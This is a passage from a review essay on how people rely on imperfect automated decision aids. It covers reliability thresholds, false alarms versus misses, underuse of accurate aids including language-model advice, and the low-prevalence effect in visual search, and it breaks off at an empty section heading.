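Many students did not seem to notice smaller changes. In the third experiment, reliability fell from 90% to 30%, 50% or 70% for 40 decisions and then recovered. Among students whose estimates clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for 4% after the largest drop, 26% after the middle one and 47% after the smallest. Some of these students may not have been trying, but that wouldn't explain why the share was higher after smaller drops.

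### Aids that get better or worse

Researchers at Dalhousie University tested longer trends, though they measured trust instead of asking people to estimate reliability. In Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, 98 people decided whether images contained more blue or orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. An aid recommended an answer, and participants got no feedback. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of 10 points every 50 trials.

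Trust fell in both groups, and in the group with the improving aid, it did not recover even when the aid became perfect. Time accounted for about 24% of the variation in trust not explained by other effects (a partial eta squared of 0.24), while the interaction between time and the direction of change accounted for 4%. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable, and their trust rose as the aid improved to 100%. The researchers concluded that a very poor start can prevent trust from recovering.

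The team at the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab suggested that people who had learned to ignore the aid could not discover that it had improved. This can't be the full explanation. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, so they must have been following at least some of its advice.

Without feedback, people who do pay attention also have trouble seeing an improvement. Suppose someone gets 70% of the images right unaided, and her errors are independent of the aid's. She agrees with a 50% reliable aid half the time and with a perfect one 70% of the time. A 50-point improvement therefore looks like a 20-point one, and the perfect aid still seems wrong in three cases out of ten.

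The fall in trust may not be robust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) used the same rising and falling schedules with 80 people, again without feedback, but had them answer before seeing the advice. Trust stayed flat in both groups. When the aid disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly (partial eta squared 0.07), although neither was significant by itself.

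This switching does not prove that people sensed the change. When the person who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a 50% reliable aid, she is wrong and the aid is right only 30% of the time. When she disagrees with a perfect aid, she is always wrong. If people feel less sure when they are wrong, they will switch more often as the aid improves, even if they don't notice the improvement.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then gave 80 people feedback after every trial, on the same schedules. They expected trust to follow reliability, but it stayed flat again. The group that started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even at the end, when the other group had the better aid. They seem to have analyzed each person's six blocks as if they came from different people, which would make this difference look more certain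 than it is.

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Change in reliability | Trust or estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first | 98 | none | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | trust fell in both groups |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, second | 49 | none | 70% to 100% | trust rose, then levelled off |
| Holland and colleagues | 80 | none | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | trust stayed flat |
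| Holland and Neyedli | 80 | every trial | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | trust stayed flat, higher after a good start |
| Strickland and colleagues | 240 | every decision | various shifts | estimates followed reliability with a lag |

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The two with 80 people come closest to a fair comparison, since both recruited online workers and used the same schedules. Starting reliability affected trust only in the one with feedback. Perhaps feedback taught people how good the aid was at first, and they then stopped revising their opinion. The students in the ship experiments also got feedback and did revise their estimates, but they were estimating how often the aid was correct, not rating their trust in it. Someone can notice that an aid is now mostly correct and still be unwilling to say she trusts it.

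Other work also suggests that trust and performance don't always change together. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), people's performance with an AI system recovered after a period of errors, but the trust they reported did not. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, varied an aid's reliability between 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, in rising or falling order. How closely people's trust followed these changes had little to do with their performance or how many failures they detected. The steps were so small that an ideal observer would need about 470 cases to tell 85% from 90% with a 5% risk of error either way. According to Rittenberg and colleagues, the paper did not report the rising and falling groups separately, so it can't show whether people followed rises or falls better.

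Pop (2013), in *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation*, had 176 people search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive than sceptical participants to both increases and decreases in its reliability.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

An operator who can check how the aid reached each recommendation has less need to keep track of how often it is right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), with 193 people who chose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions. The aid was 65% reliable for some people and 90% for others. One display showed the scores the aid had given each vehicle, and another also showed how it had calculated them. Participants got feedback after each mission.

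With the simpler display, people made less accurate use of correct recommendations from the 65% aid than from the 90% aid. The fuller display removed this difference but did not help people catch the 90% aid's mistakes. They rejected 67% of its wrong recommendations with the simpler display and 65% with the fuller one. With the fuller display, people using the 65% aid rejected 76%.

The evidence on wrong recommendations is fairly weak, because each person with the 90% aid received at most 12 of them and the interaction between display and reliability was not significant. Reliability also stayed constant for each person, so the study did not test whether the fuller display helps people notice a decline. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the 90% aid did not examine the extra detail closely, but they did not use eye tracking, so they could not rule out that people had read the detail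 and failed to understand it.

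## The reliability below which an aid stops helping

If an aid gets bad enough, the person using it would do better without it. The reliability threshold is the point at which a person with the aid does no better than the same person without it. The figure people usually quote is 70%. It comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), a review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They had called an earlier version *Is there a magic number 7 (to the minus 1)?*

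### Where the 70% comes from

Wickens and Dixon collected experiments on diagnostic aids, which judge whether a problem is present. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) lists the four criteria an experiment had to meet. Participants had to be able to see all the raw information the aid used. The experiment had to include one condition without the aid and one with an imperfect aid. The published account had to give enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability. Participants also had to know, from training or from the experimenters, that the aid could make mistakes. The 70% figure therefore applies to people who expect errors, not to someone facing a first failure without warning.

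Sixteen studies qualified and provided 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored +2 or −2, for example when people did significantly worse than with another version of the aid that was itself worse than no aid. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

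That interval describes where the average line crosses zero, so an aid above 77% reliability may not help, and one below 63% may not do harm. The scores also depend on each study's size, because the same benefit can be significant with 100 people but not with 10.

Some of the comparisons with unaided performance were also poor. Rein and colleagues later rejected several of the 16 studies for this reason, including the 1993 gauge experiments and Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment.

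### The reanalysis for air traffic control

Rein and colleagues worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose Conflict Probe software warns air traffic controllers, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft may come too close. The agency had reason to want a threshold because it was considering putting the warnings on the main radar display, and controllers generally thought too many of them were false.

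The team kept the four conditions but replaced the scores with Cohen's *d*, the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They analysed 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which had been in the original review. The best-fitting line was

*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. Reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in how much the aids helped.

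To measure the uncertainty in the 65% estimate, they drew a million random samples from the 34 comparisons, with repeats allowed, and fitted a line to each. The middle 95% of the crossing points ran from 39% to 72%. This range may be too narrow, because the method treats comparisons from the same study as independent.

Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and together they reported nine such comparisons. Both came from the same research group and used similar simulated flying tasks. Without these two studies, there would be no crossover to estimate. In all nine comparisons, people were doing several tasks and the one measured was not their main task. When people had only one task, the aid always helped at least slightly.

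Aids of similar reliability also had very different effects. In one of the two flying studies, an aid with 64% reliability lowered performance by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. In an artificial visual search task by Galster and colleagues, an aid with 67% reliability raised performance by about 3 standard deviations. Another aid with 67% reliability made almost no difference for certified air traffic controllers.

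Rein and colleagues also looked for a threshold in the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. For example, the bottling plant's camera diverts 90 cracked bottles and 99 sound ones, so its positive predictive value is 48%. None of the three measures was dependably related to the benefit of the aid. A higher false alarm rate seemed to go with a smaller benefit, but with a larger one after the researchers removed four influential comparisons out of 22. With so few comparisons, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

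### How counting changes the score

Reliability in these analyses is the number of hits and correct rejections divided by the total number of cases. A correct rejection is a case in which the aid correctly gives no alert, so the reliability figure depends on which instances without an alert are counted as cases.

FAA engineers tested the Conflict Probe on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, changing the timing of flights to create more conflicts. They defined a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. The test included about 17,000 pairs that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other. If two aircraft passed 24 miles apart and the software gave no alert, that counted as a correct rejection, although few controllers would have worried about such a pair.

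Rein and colleagues calculated reliability with and without credit for correct rejections. The Washington figures are the best from 30 test runs, and the Chicago figures are from a similar test with somewhat wider limits:

| Cases counted | Washington | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the test | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Hits, misses and false alarms only | 19.2% | 24.4% |

The software was far above the 39–72% range for the threshold by the first count and far below it by the second. Neither count is satisfactory, because the first includes easy cases as successes and the second leaves out near misses that the software correctly ignored but that might have worried a controller. Rein and colleagues concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs mattered.

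The bottling plant's camera has the same problem. It is 98.9% reliable over all bottles, but 45% reliable if we leave out the sound bottles it correctly passed.

The studies behind the threshold also counted cases differently. Correct rejections made up anywhere from 0% to 95% of the cases. In a simulated air traffic task by Hitchcock and colleagues, one aid was 95% reliable but caught only 40% of the targets, and only 40% of its alerts were correct. Without the correct rejections, its reliability would be about 25%, yet it improved performance by about half a standard deviation. The threshold is therefore of little use to a designer whose own aid isn't scored in a comparable way.

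### Whose accuracy the aid has to beat

Even with perfectly consistent counting, no single threshold would apply to everyone. Suppose a person is right in a share *u* of cases without help, and the aid is right in a share *r*. If she follows the aid on a random share *q* of cases and uses her own judgement on the rest, her accuracy is

*qr* + (1 − *q*)*u* = *u* + *q*(*r* − *u*).

The aid helps her only if its reliability, *r*, is greater than her unaided accuracy, *u*. If she follows a 70% reliable aid half the time, her accuracy rises to 65% if it was 60% unaided, but falls to 75% if it was 80%.

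Rein and colleagues had a similar worry that even an aid with 80% or 90% reliability might make experienced air traffic controllers perform worse, because they already perform well. Most participants in the 12 studies were not experts at the task, so they had more room to improve.

People can choose when to follow an aid, though, so even one that is less accurate than they are can help. Suppose 60% of cases are easy, and someone is right in 95% of those and 55% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 79%. If a 70% reliable aid is equally good on both kinds of case and she follows it only on the hard ones, her accuracy rises to 85%. Someone who weighed the aid's advice ideally would never do worse for having it, because she could ignore bad advice.

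This last argument holds only if receiving advice takes no time or effort. In practice, checking an alert takes time and interrupts other work, so an aid can do harm even if its user judges every alert correctly.

An aid that points things out without hiding anything can be useful at a reliability well below 70%. De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) found that people searched better with a system that missed as many as 70% of the targets than with no system. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, explain that each target the system marks is one fewer to find, while an unmarked target looks just as it would without the system. The display described in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John, Manes and colleagues, 2004) also keeps the raw information visible. It dims the symbols of aircraft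 that it rates as less threatening instead of removing them, so a naval operator can still check whether it has dimmed the wrong one.

However, people don't always stop depending on an aid when it gets worse than they are. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe say this becomes a problem at about 75% reliability, citing earlier work in which people kept using advice they would have done better to ignore. In the formula above, the loss is *q*(*u* − *r*), so it grows as the aid gets worse and as the person follows it more often, which a busy person may do because she has no time to check.

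### Why false alarms and misses do different harm

Two aids that make the same number of errors can affect people differently if one gives more false alarms and the other misses more problems. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people get tired of checking for nothing. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because people have to keep watching for problems that the alarm doesn't detect.

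*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to several locations, looked for camouflaged targets and watched gauges for 30-second system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers described as 60% reliable. One of these alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

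| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of looking time spent on gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

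When pilots were only flying, both imperfect alarms helped them respond faster. When a failure occurred while they were inspecting a target, pilots with either imperfect alarm detected far fewer failures than pilots with no alarm. Whether an alarm was reliable enough to help therefore depended on what the pilot was doing at the time. This complicates the common assumption that aids are most useful to busy people.

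Eye tracking showed how false alarms and misses each harmed performance. In the busy periods, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with 4 seconds for pilots whose alarm was prone to misses. The pilots with the false-alarm-prone system then seem to have spent several more seconds checking the gauges before responding. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm reacted quickly when it sounded, but they spent more time watching the gauges than pilots with no alarm. They also found fewer camouflaged targets, 61% compared with 89%, although the differences between the groups on that task were not significant.

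The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests suggest that only about eight pilots per group contributed to these results. The difference in detection between the two imperfect alarms was barely significant, but the difference in response time was clearer.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a stronger test, in which the alarms made many more errors. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

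Both alarms were 60% reliable. One was always right when it was silent and right 56% of the time when it sounded, and the other had these two rates swapped. An ideal user would have told failures from normal trials equally well with either.

The students did no better with either 60% reliable alarm than without one. Their sensitivity (d′) was 3.03 without an alarm, 2.61 with the alarm that missed failures and 2.04 with the one that gave false alarms. Only the false alarms made them significantly worse than having no alarm. False alarms also more than doubled response times, from 0.8 to 1.9 seconds.

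The false alarms also reduced reliance, which Meyer's distinction does not predict. When the alarm was silent, students whose system gave false alarms tracked the target less well than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system.

Students wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the misses, whereas Foroughi and colleagues found that people overlooked misses more often than false alarms. The results probably differ because Dixon and colleagues told students which kind of error to expect, and those with the miss-prone alarm encountered 32 misses. People can watch for misses when they are this common, though their other work suffers somewhat.

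Monfort and colleagues likewise found that false alarms did more harm than misses when 140 people searched images for tanks using marks placed by an imperfect system. However, their reliability figure was the hit rate in the version with misses and the positive predictive value in the version with false alarms. At 25% reliability, the version with misses marked 9 of 36 tanks and nothing else, while the version with false alarms placed 36 marks, 9 on tanks and 27 on houses.

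Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, found that pilots performed better with an alert that gave more false alarms and fewer misses. In two experiments, student pilots tracked a target while a 75% reliable alert helped them spot aircraft on a collision course. The alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

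Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A conflict gets easier to judge as the aircraft approach each other, so a pilot who hesitates after a doubtful alert may make a better decision. In the drone task, hesitating only used up the 30 seconds. The result also comes from comparing two separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups.

### When people choose to check

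A figure near 70% also appears in research on how people behave, not just how well they perform. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. The more often alerts were correct, the more often people followed them without checking, and the same was true when the aid stayed silent. Blind following became more common than checking when alerts were correct about 70% of the time and silence about 60% of the time.

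Schuler took the similarity to Wickens and Dixon's figure as a sign that people check when they should. I don't think it shows this, because Wickens and Dixon's figure is the share of all cases that an aid gets right, while Schuler's figure for alerts is the share of alerts that are correct. The bottling plant's camera is right in 98.9% of all cases, but only 48% of its alerts are correct. Schuler's data on checking also came from only three articles for alerts and two for silence.

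The same dissertation contains a more useful way of deciding when to check, proposed by Schuler's adviser, Jessie Yang. If a check always reveals the truth, checking an alert is the best choice when its chance of being correct is between

*k* / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

and

1 − *k* / (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm),

where *k* is the cost of the check. Below this range it is best to ignore the alert, and above it to act on the alert without checking. If each value and cost is 10 points and a check costs 5, the range is 25% to 75%. If a check costs only 2, it widens to 10% to 90%. The limits therefore depend on what is at stake and how easily people can check. In Schuler's experiment with 125 students, behaviour moved towards this rule with experience, but Schuler thinks the rule needs further testing.

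In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) still cite the older threshold, giving it as 70–75%. They tested aids on either side of it but did not re-estimate it. In each of two experiments, 36 students sorted shapes into two categories with a 50% reliable aid, an 82% reliable aid or no aid.

The 50% aid, which was no better than chance, slowed people down in both experiments but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. People could learn to ignore it because they got feedback and each aid had its own picture. In the second experiment, the 82% aid made people more accurate than no aid on the difficult shapes but not on the easy ones, as expected if the threshold depends on how well people do unaided. The first experiment may understate the harm from bad advice, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who got more than half of the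 difficult shapes wrong when the 82% aid misled them. These students may have relied on the aid most.

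## Why people get too little from very accurate aids

Some experiments have found the opposite of complacency. In simple judgement tasks where people can see the evidence themselves, they overrule very accurate aids too often, and many would do better if they always followed the aid. They lose more accuracy this way when the aid is better. Researchers call this "disuse", and Jason McCarley and his colleagues have produced much of the evidence for it.

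### The best possible result

Suppose a person working alone has a sensitivity (d′) of *h* and the aid has a sensitivity of *a*. If they make errors independently and the aid reports how strong its evidence is, the best sensitivity they can reach together is

√(*h*² + *a*²).

Most alarms say only yes or no, which leaves out how sure the aid is. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best joint result for many combinations of person and yes-or-no aid. They found a close approximation:

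√(*h*² + *a*² − 0.3*ha*).

A person can add almost nothing to an aid that is much more sensitive than they are. If the person and the aid both have a sensitivity of 1, their best joint sensitivity is about 1.30. If the person's sensitivity is 1 and the aid's is 3, the best joint sensitivity is about 3.02. When half of all cases are problems, that raises accuracy from 93.3% with the aid alone to 93.4%.

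She can lower accuracy a lot, though. If she follows the aid on a random half of the cases and her own judgement on the rest, accuracy falls to 81%. Her own answer would differ from the aid's in about a third of cases, but an ideal user in her position would overrule the aid in only about one case in 500. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that taking more advice from a more accurate AI can improve joint accuracy even for people who are poor at spotting bad advice.

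The benchmark assumes that the aid's errors are independent of the person's, which an experimenter can arrange by generating the aid's errors at random. In real work, a crack that the camera misses may also be hard for the worker to see, which would lower the best result the two could achieve together.

### How far short people fall

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) tested 113 people across three experiments. Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. The true mix was about 52 to 48. They did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid they knew was 93% reliable. The image stayed on the screen until they answered, and they then learned whether they were right.

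People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have scored about 93% by copying it. The table compares their sensitivity with what they would have achieved using various strategies:

| Strategy | How far participants fell below it (d′) |
|---|---|
| Weigh the aid's graded evidence and one's own ideally | 1.00 |
| Weigh the two equally | 0.92 |
| Use the aid's yes-or-no answer ideally | 0.69 |
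| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | 0.46 |
| Always follow whichever of the two is more accurate | 0.29 |
| Side with the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 (participants did better) |

In two of the experiments, the aid gave a number showing how strong its evidence was along with its answer, but this helped people no more than the answer alone. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley changed how the aid displayed its advice, but people didn't use it any better.

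People did even worse in a more realistic task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants used a 93% reliable aid to search X-ray images for a knife, and their results came closest to those of the coin-toss strategy. But people can combine two opinions better than this. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reported that pairs of people working together were much more efficient than people working with an aid.

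### Why the gap grows as the aid improves

To use a yes-or-no aid well, a person needs two response criteria. She should accept weaker evidence of a problem when the aid reports one, and demand stronger evidence when it doesn't. Researchers call this the contingent-cutoff strategy. Suppose problems and normal cases are equally common, both kinds of error cost the same, and the aid is right in a share *r* of each kind of case. Each criterion should then be

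ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) / *h*

standard deviations from the neutral point. The distance should be larger for a better aid, and also for a person who finds the task harder.

In the dot experiments, participants should ideally have moved their criteria by an average of 1.19. They moved them in the right direction, but only by 0.54 when the aid indicated "orange" and 0.60 when it indicated "blue". The data fitted another explanation equally well, which is that people might defer to the aid on some trials, however sure they are of their own answer. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, found that a mixture of the two strategies fitted best in a task with numerical readings.

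People who shift their decision criteria only half as far as they should lose little accuracy with a poor aid and more with a good one. For a person with a sensitivity of 2, who is right 84% of the time alone, the loss is 0.1 percentage points with a 60% reliable aid, 1.4 with an 85% aid and 1.8 with a 96% aid. With the 96% aid, she is right 94.8% of the time and would do better by copying it. The loss can therefore grow as aids improve, even if people trust better aids more.

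Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, and the 60% aid did not. People still came close to the ideal with the 60% aid, because even an ideal user would have gained hardly anything from it. They used the more reliable aids much less efficiently.

In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) also varied the difficulty of the task, giving different people different combinations of difficulty and reliability. The 127 participants worked both with and without an aid. The researchers compared them with an ideal contingent-cutoff user, using the method in a supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. People fell short of the ideal in every condition. They fell furthest short when the aid was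 most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they should have moved their criteria the most.

People show a similar pattern when they use language models. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. The models raised workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%, but workers gave the models' information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. With GPT-4o, workers were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, they did about as well as the model alone.

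When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. If they had used a rule based on their own confidence and the model's accuracy on each question, they would have followed it 92% of the time and raised joint accuracy to 87.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workers because they didn't know the model's accuracy on each question, which Kong and colleagues measured by running the model repeatedly.

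People sometimes underuse AI advice only slightly. In the question-answering study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right. The strongest teams tended to use the AI too little, and the weakest too much.

Overconfidence may explain much of the disuse. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy and, to a lesser extent, because they underestimated the AI's.

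### A small experiment with graded alarms

An X-ray experiment fits this pattern only partly. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 graduate students searched baggage images for weapons and other forbidden items. Each student used an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, with six students at each level. One version of the alarm had two levels, "Danger" and "Safe". A graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases.

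With the graded alarm, students' average sensitivity was highest at 80% reliability. At 90% it fell to 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. With the two-message alarm, sensitivity kept rising and reached about 2.84 at 90%. Zhou puts the students' unaided sensitivity at about 2, which would make the best possible result about 3.0. Students with the two-message alarm therefore seem to have used an accurate aid quite well.

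Zhou suggests that the extra messages help when the aid is often wrong and mostly confuse people when it is nearly always right. However, the graded alarm's results did not differ significantly between the three reliability levels, so the peak at 80% reliability may be due to chance. The difference between the two alarms at 90% reliability was significant. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the aid, although disuse of the aid would produce that result.

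The aid also drew a red rectangle around any item it flagged, which may be why the two-message alarm worked so well. Meyer and Kuchar describe an earlier experiment in which people benefited from a cue only when it showed them where to look. A rectangle shows the person which item to check, whereas the aid in the 2021 baggage study gave only a text message.

### Judging the evidence and deciding whether to look

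A person supervising an aid decides whether to examine the evidence herself and, if she does, how much weight to give her own judgement. In the dot task she has little choice about looking, because the image is in front of her, she has nothing else to do and she must answer every time. In the multi-task gauge experiments, she has to take her attention off other work to look, and she doesn't have to respond when the software seems to be working. If she doesn't look, she accepts the software's output by default, even if she would have overruled it had she looked.

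People can therefore look too little and also give the aid too little weight when they do look. The two lines of research also use different scores, which makes the conflict seem larger than it is. The table shows calculated results for a person with a sensitivity of 2 and a yes-or-no aid with a sensitivity of 3:

| How she uses the aid | Aid's errors she catches | Aid's correct answers she overrules | Final accuracy |
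|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it every time | 0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Moves her criteria as far as she should | 38% | 1% | 94.9% |
| Moves them half as far | 63% | 5% | 93.0% |
| Ignores it | 84% | 16% | 84.1% |

An ideal user catches only 38% of the aid's errors, not much more than the 33% caught by the constant-reliability group in the 1993 gauge experiment. A user who gives the aid too little weight catches 63% but gives less accurate final answers. A researcher who looked only at failure detection rates would think the ideal user was complacent and the other was watchful.

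This doesn't excuse the participants in the gauge experiments, where the failures were clear enough to anyone who kept looking. But when the person is at 1 and the aid at 3, not looking does almost no harm, because her own judgement adds so little. This may be why Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people the AI's predictions added negligible benefit once the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people handled the rest.

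There is some evidence that the same people both give an aid too little weight and put less effort into the task themselves. Participants in the fact-checking experiment responded too little to the AI's predictions, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Meyer and Kuchar describe a much older experiment in which people listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue. They generally gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly accurate they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound was still the better source.

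Zhou's students also tried a mode that hid every bag the aid judged safe. Those with the 90% reliable aid rated this mode highest, although it would hide about 3 of every 30 forbidden items.

Most ordinary checking is probably closer to the gauge task. Someone reviewing an automated summary has to open the original documents to find an error, and has other work waiting. The bottling worker has to turn away from the labelling machine. A radiologist who reports on every scan is closer to the dot task, but even she can choose how carefully to look. In all these jobs, the checker can still fall into disuse after she has looked and formed an opinion, for example by "correcting" something that was right.

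Researchers could test this explanation by hiding the images in the dot task. Participants would see the aid's answer and then decide whether to open the image. Opening it would take a few seconds away from a tracking task. Each group would have an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. On a random tenth of trials the image would open by itself, so the experimenters could measure how people weigh evidence they had not chosen to see.

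If the explanation is right, people with better aids will open fewer images but will still give the aid too little weight when an image opens automatically. If they open just as many, or if the second task alone makes them give the aid its proper weight, something else must explain why the two sets of results differ. Feedback is one possibility, because people got it after every trial in the dot task but not in the gauge task.

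## Rare errors and the low-prevalence effect

People miss rare things even when no machine is helping them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain the thing being searched for. Only about one in a thousand of the bottles that the plant's camera lets through is cracked, so the worker might miss cracks because they are rare, whatever she thinks of the camera.

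Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described the low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked at greyscale images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, resembling X-rays of luggage, and said whether one of the objects was a tool. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that they missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

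### Slips of the hand, hasty searches and stricter criteria

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses came from pressing the wrong key out of habit. After pressing "absent" hundreds of times, someone may press it again just as they notice the target. Twenty people searched for tools at three levels of prevalence, and half of them had an extra key that reversed their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. Those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences between levels were no longer significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect when people can correct their mistakes.

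That conclusion went too far, since ten people are too few to show that 4% and 10% are really the same. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had 24 people search mammograms into which the researchers had pasted cancers, and gave them a key to correct their mistakes. At 2% prevalence, people missed 18.5% of cancers before corrections and 10.2% after, so slips explained nearly half of those misses. A large prevalence effect remained, since people missed only 0.7% of cancers at 50% prevalence after corrections.

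Very common targets produce the opposite bias. An abstract quoted in Schneier's (2010) *The Limits of Visual Inspection* reports that people raised more false alarms when 98% of bags contained a target, but didn't answer "present" any faster. Habitual fast key-pressing therefore can't fully explain the effect of prevalence.

Two other explanations are that people stop searching sooner and that they want more evidence before reporting a target. Wolfe and Van Wert's multiple-decision model includes both. When targets are rare, people usually answer "absent" faster and look at fewer of the objects in each image, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. But they still miss many targets when experimenters slow them down, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting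 as the explanation in moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering, based on a study of 60 people.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's response criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

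A higher criterion in these statistics doesn't prove that people wanted more evidence, because searching less of each image has a similar effect. Fleck and Mitroff's data help separate the two explanations. Without the correction key, the share of tools found fell by about a quarter, from 90% at 50% prevalence to 69% at 2%. If people had only searched a quarter less of each image, false alarms should also have fallen by about a quarter, from 0.70% to 0.54%, but they fell to 0.06%. The two observed rates come from only about 7 and 6 false alarms, but a drop that large suggests that people became stricter.

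### What an ideal observer would do

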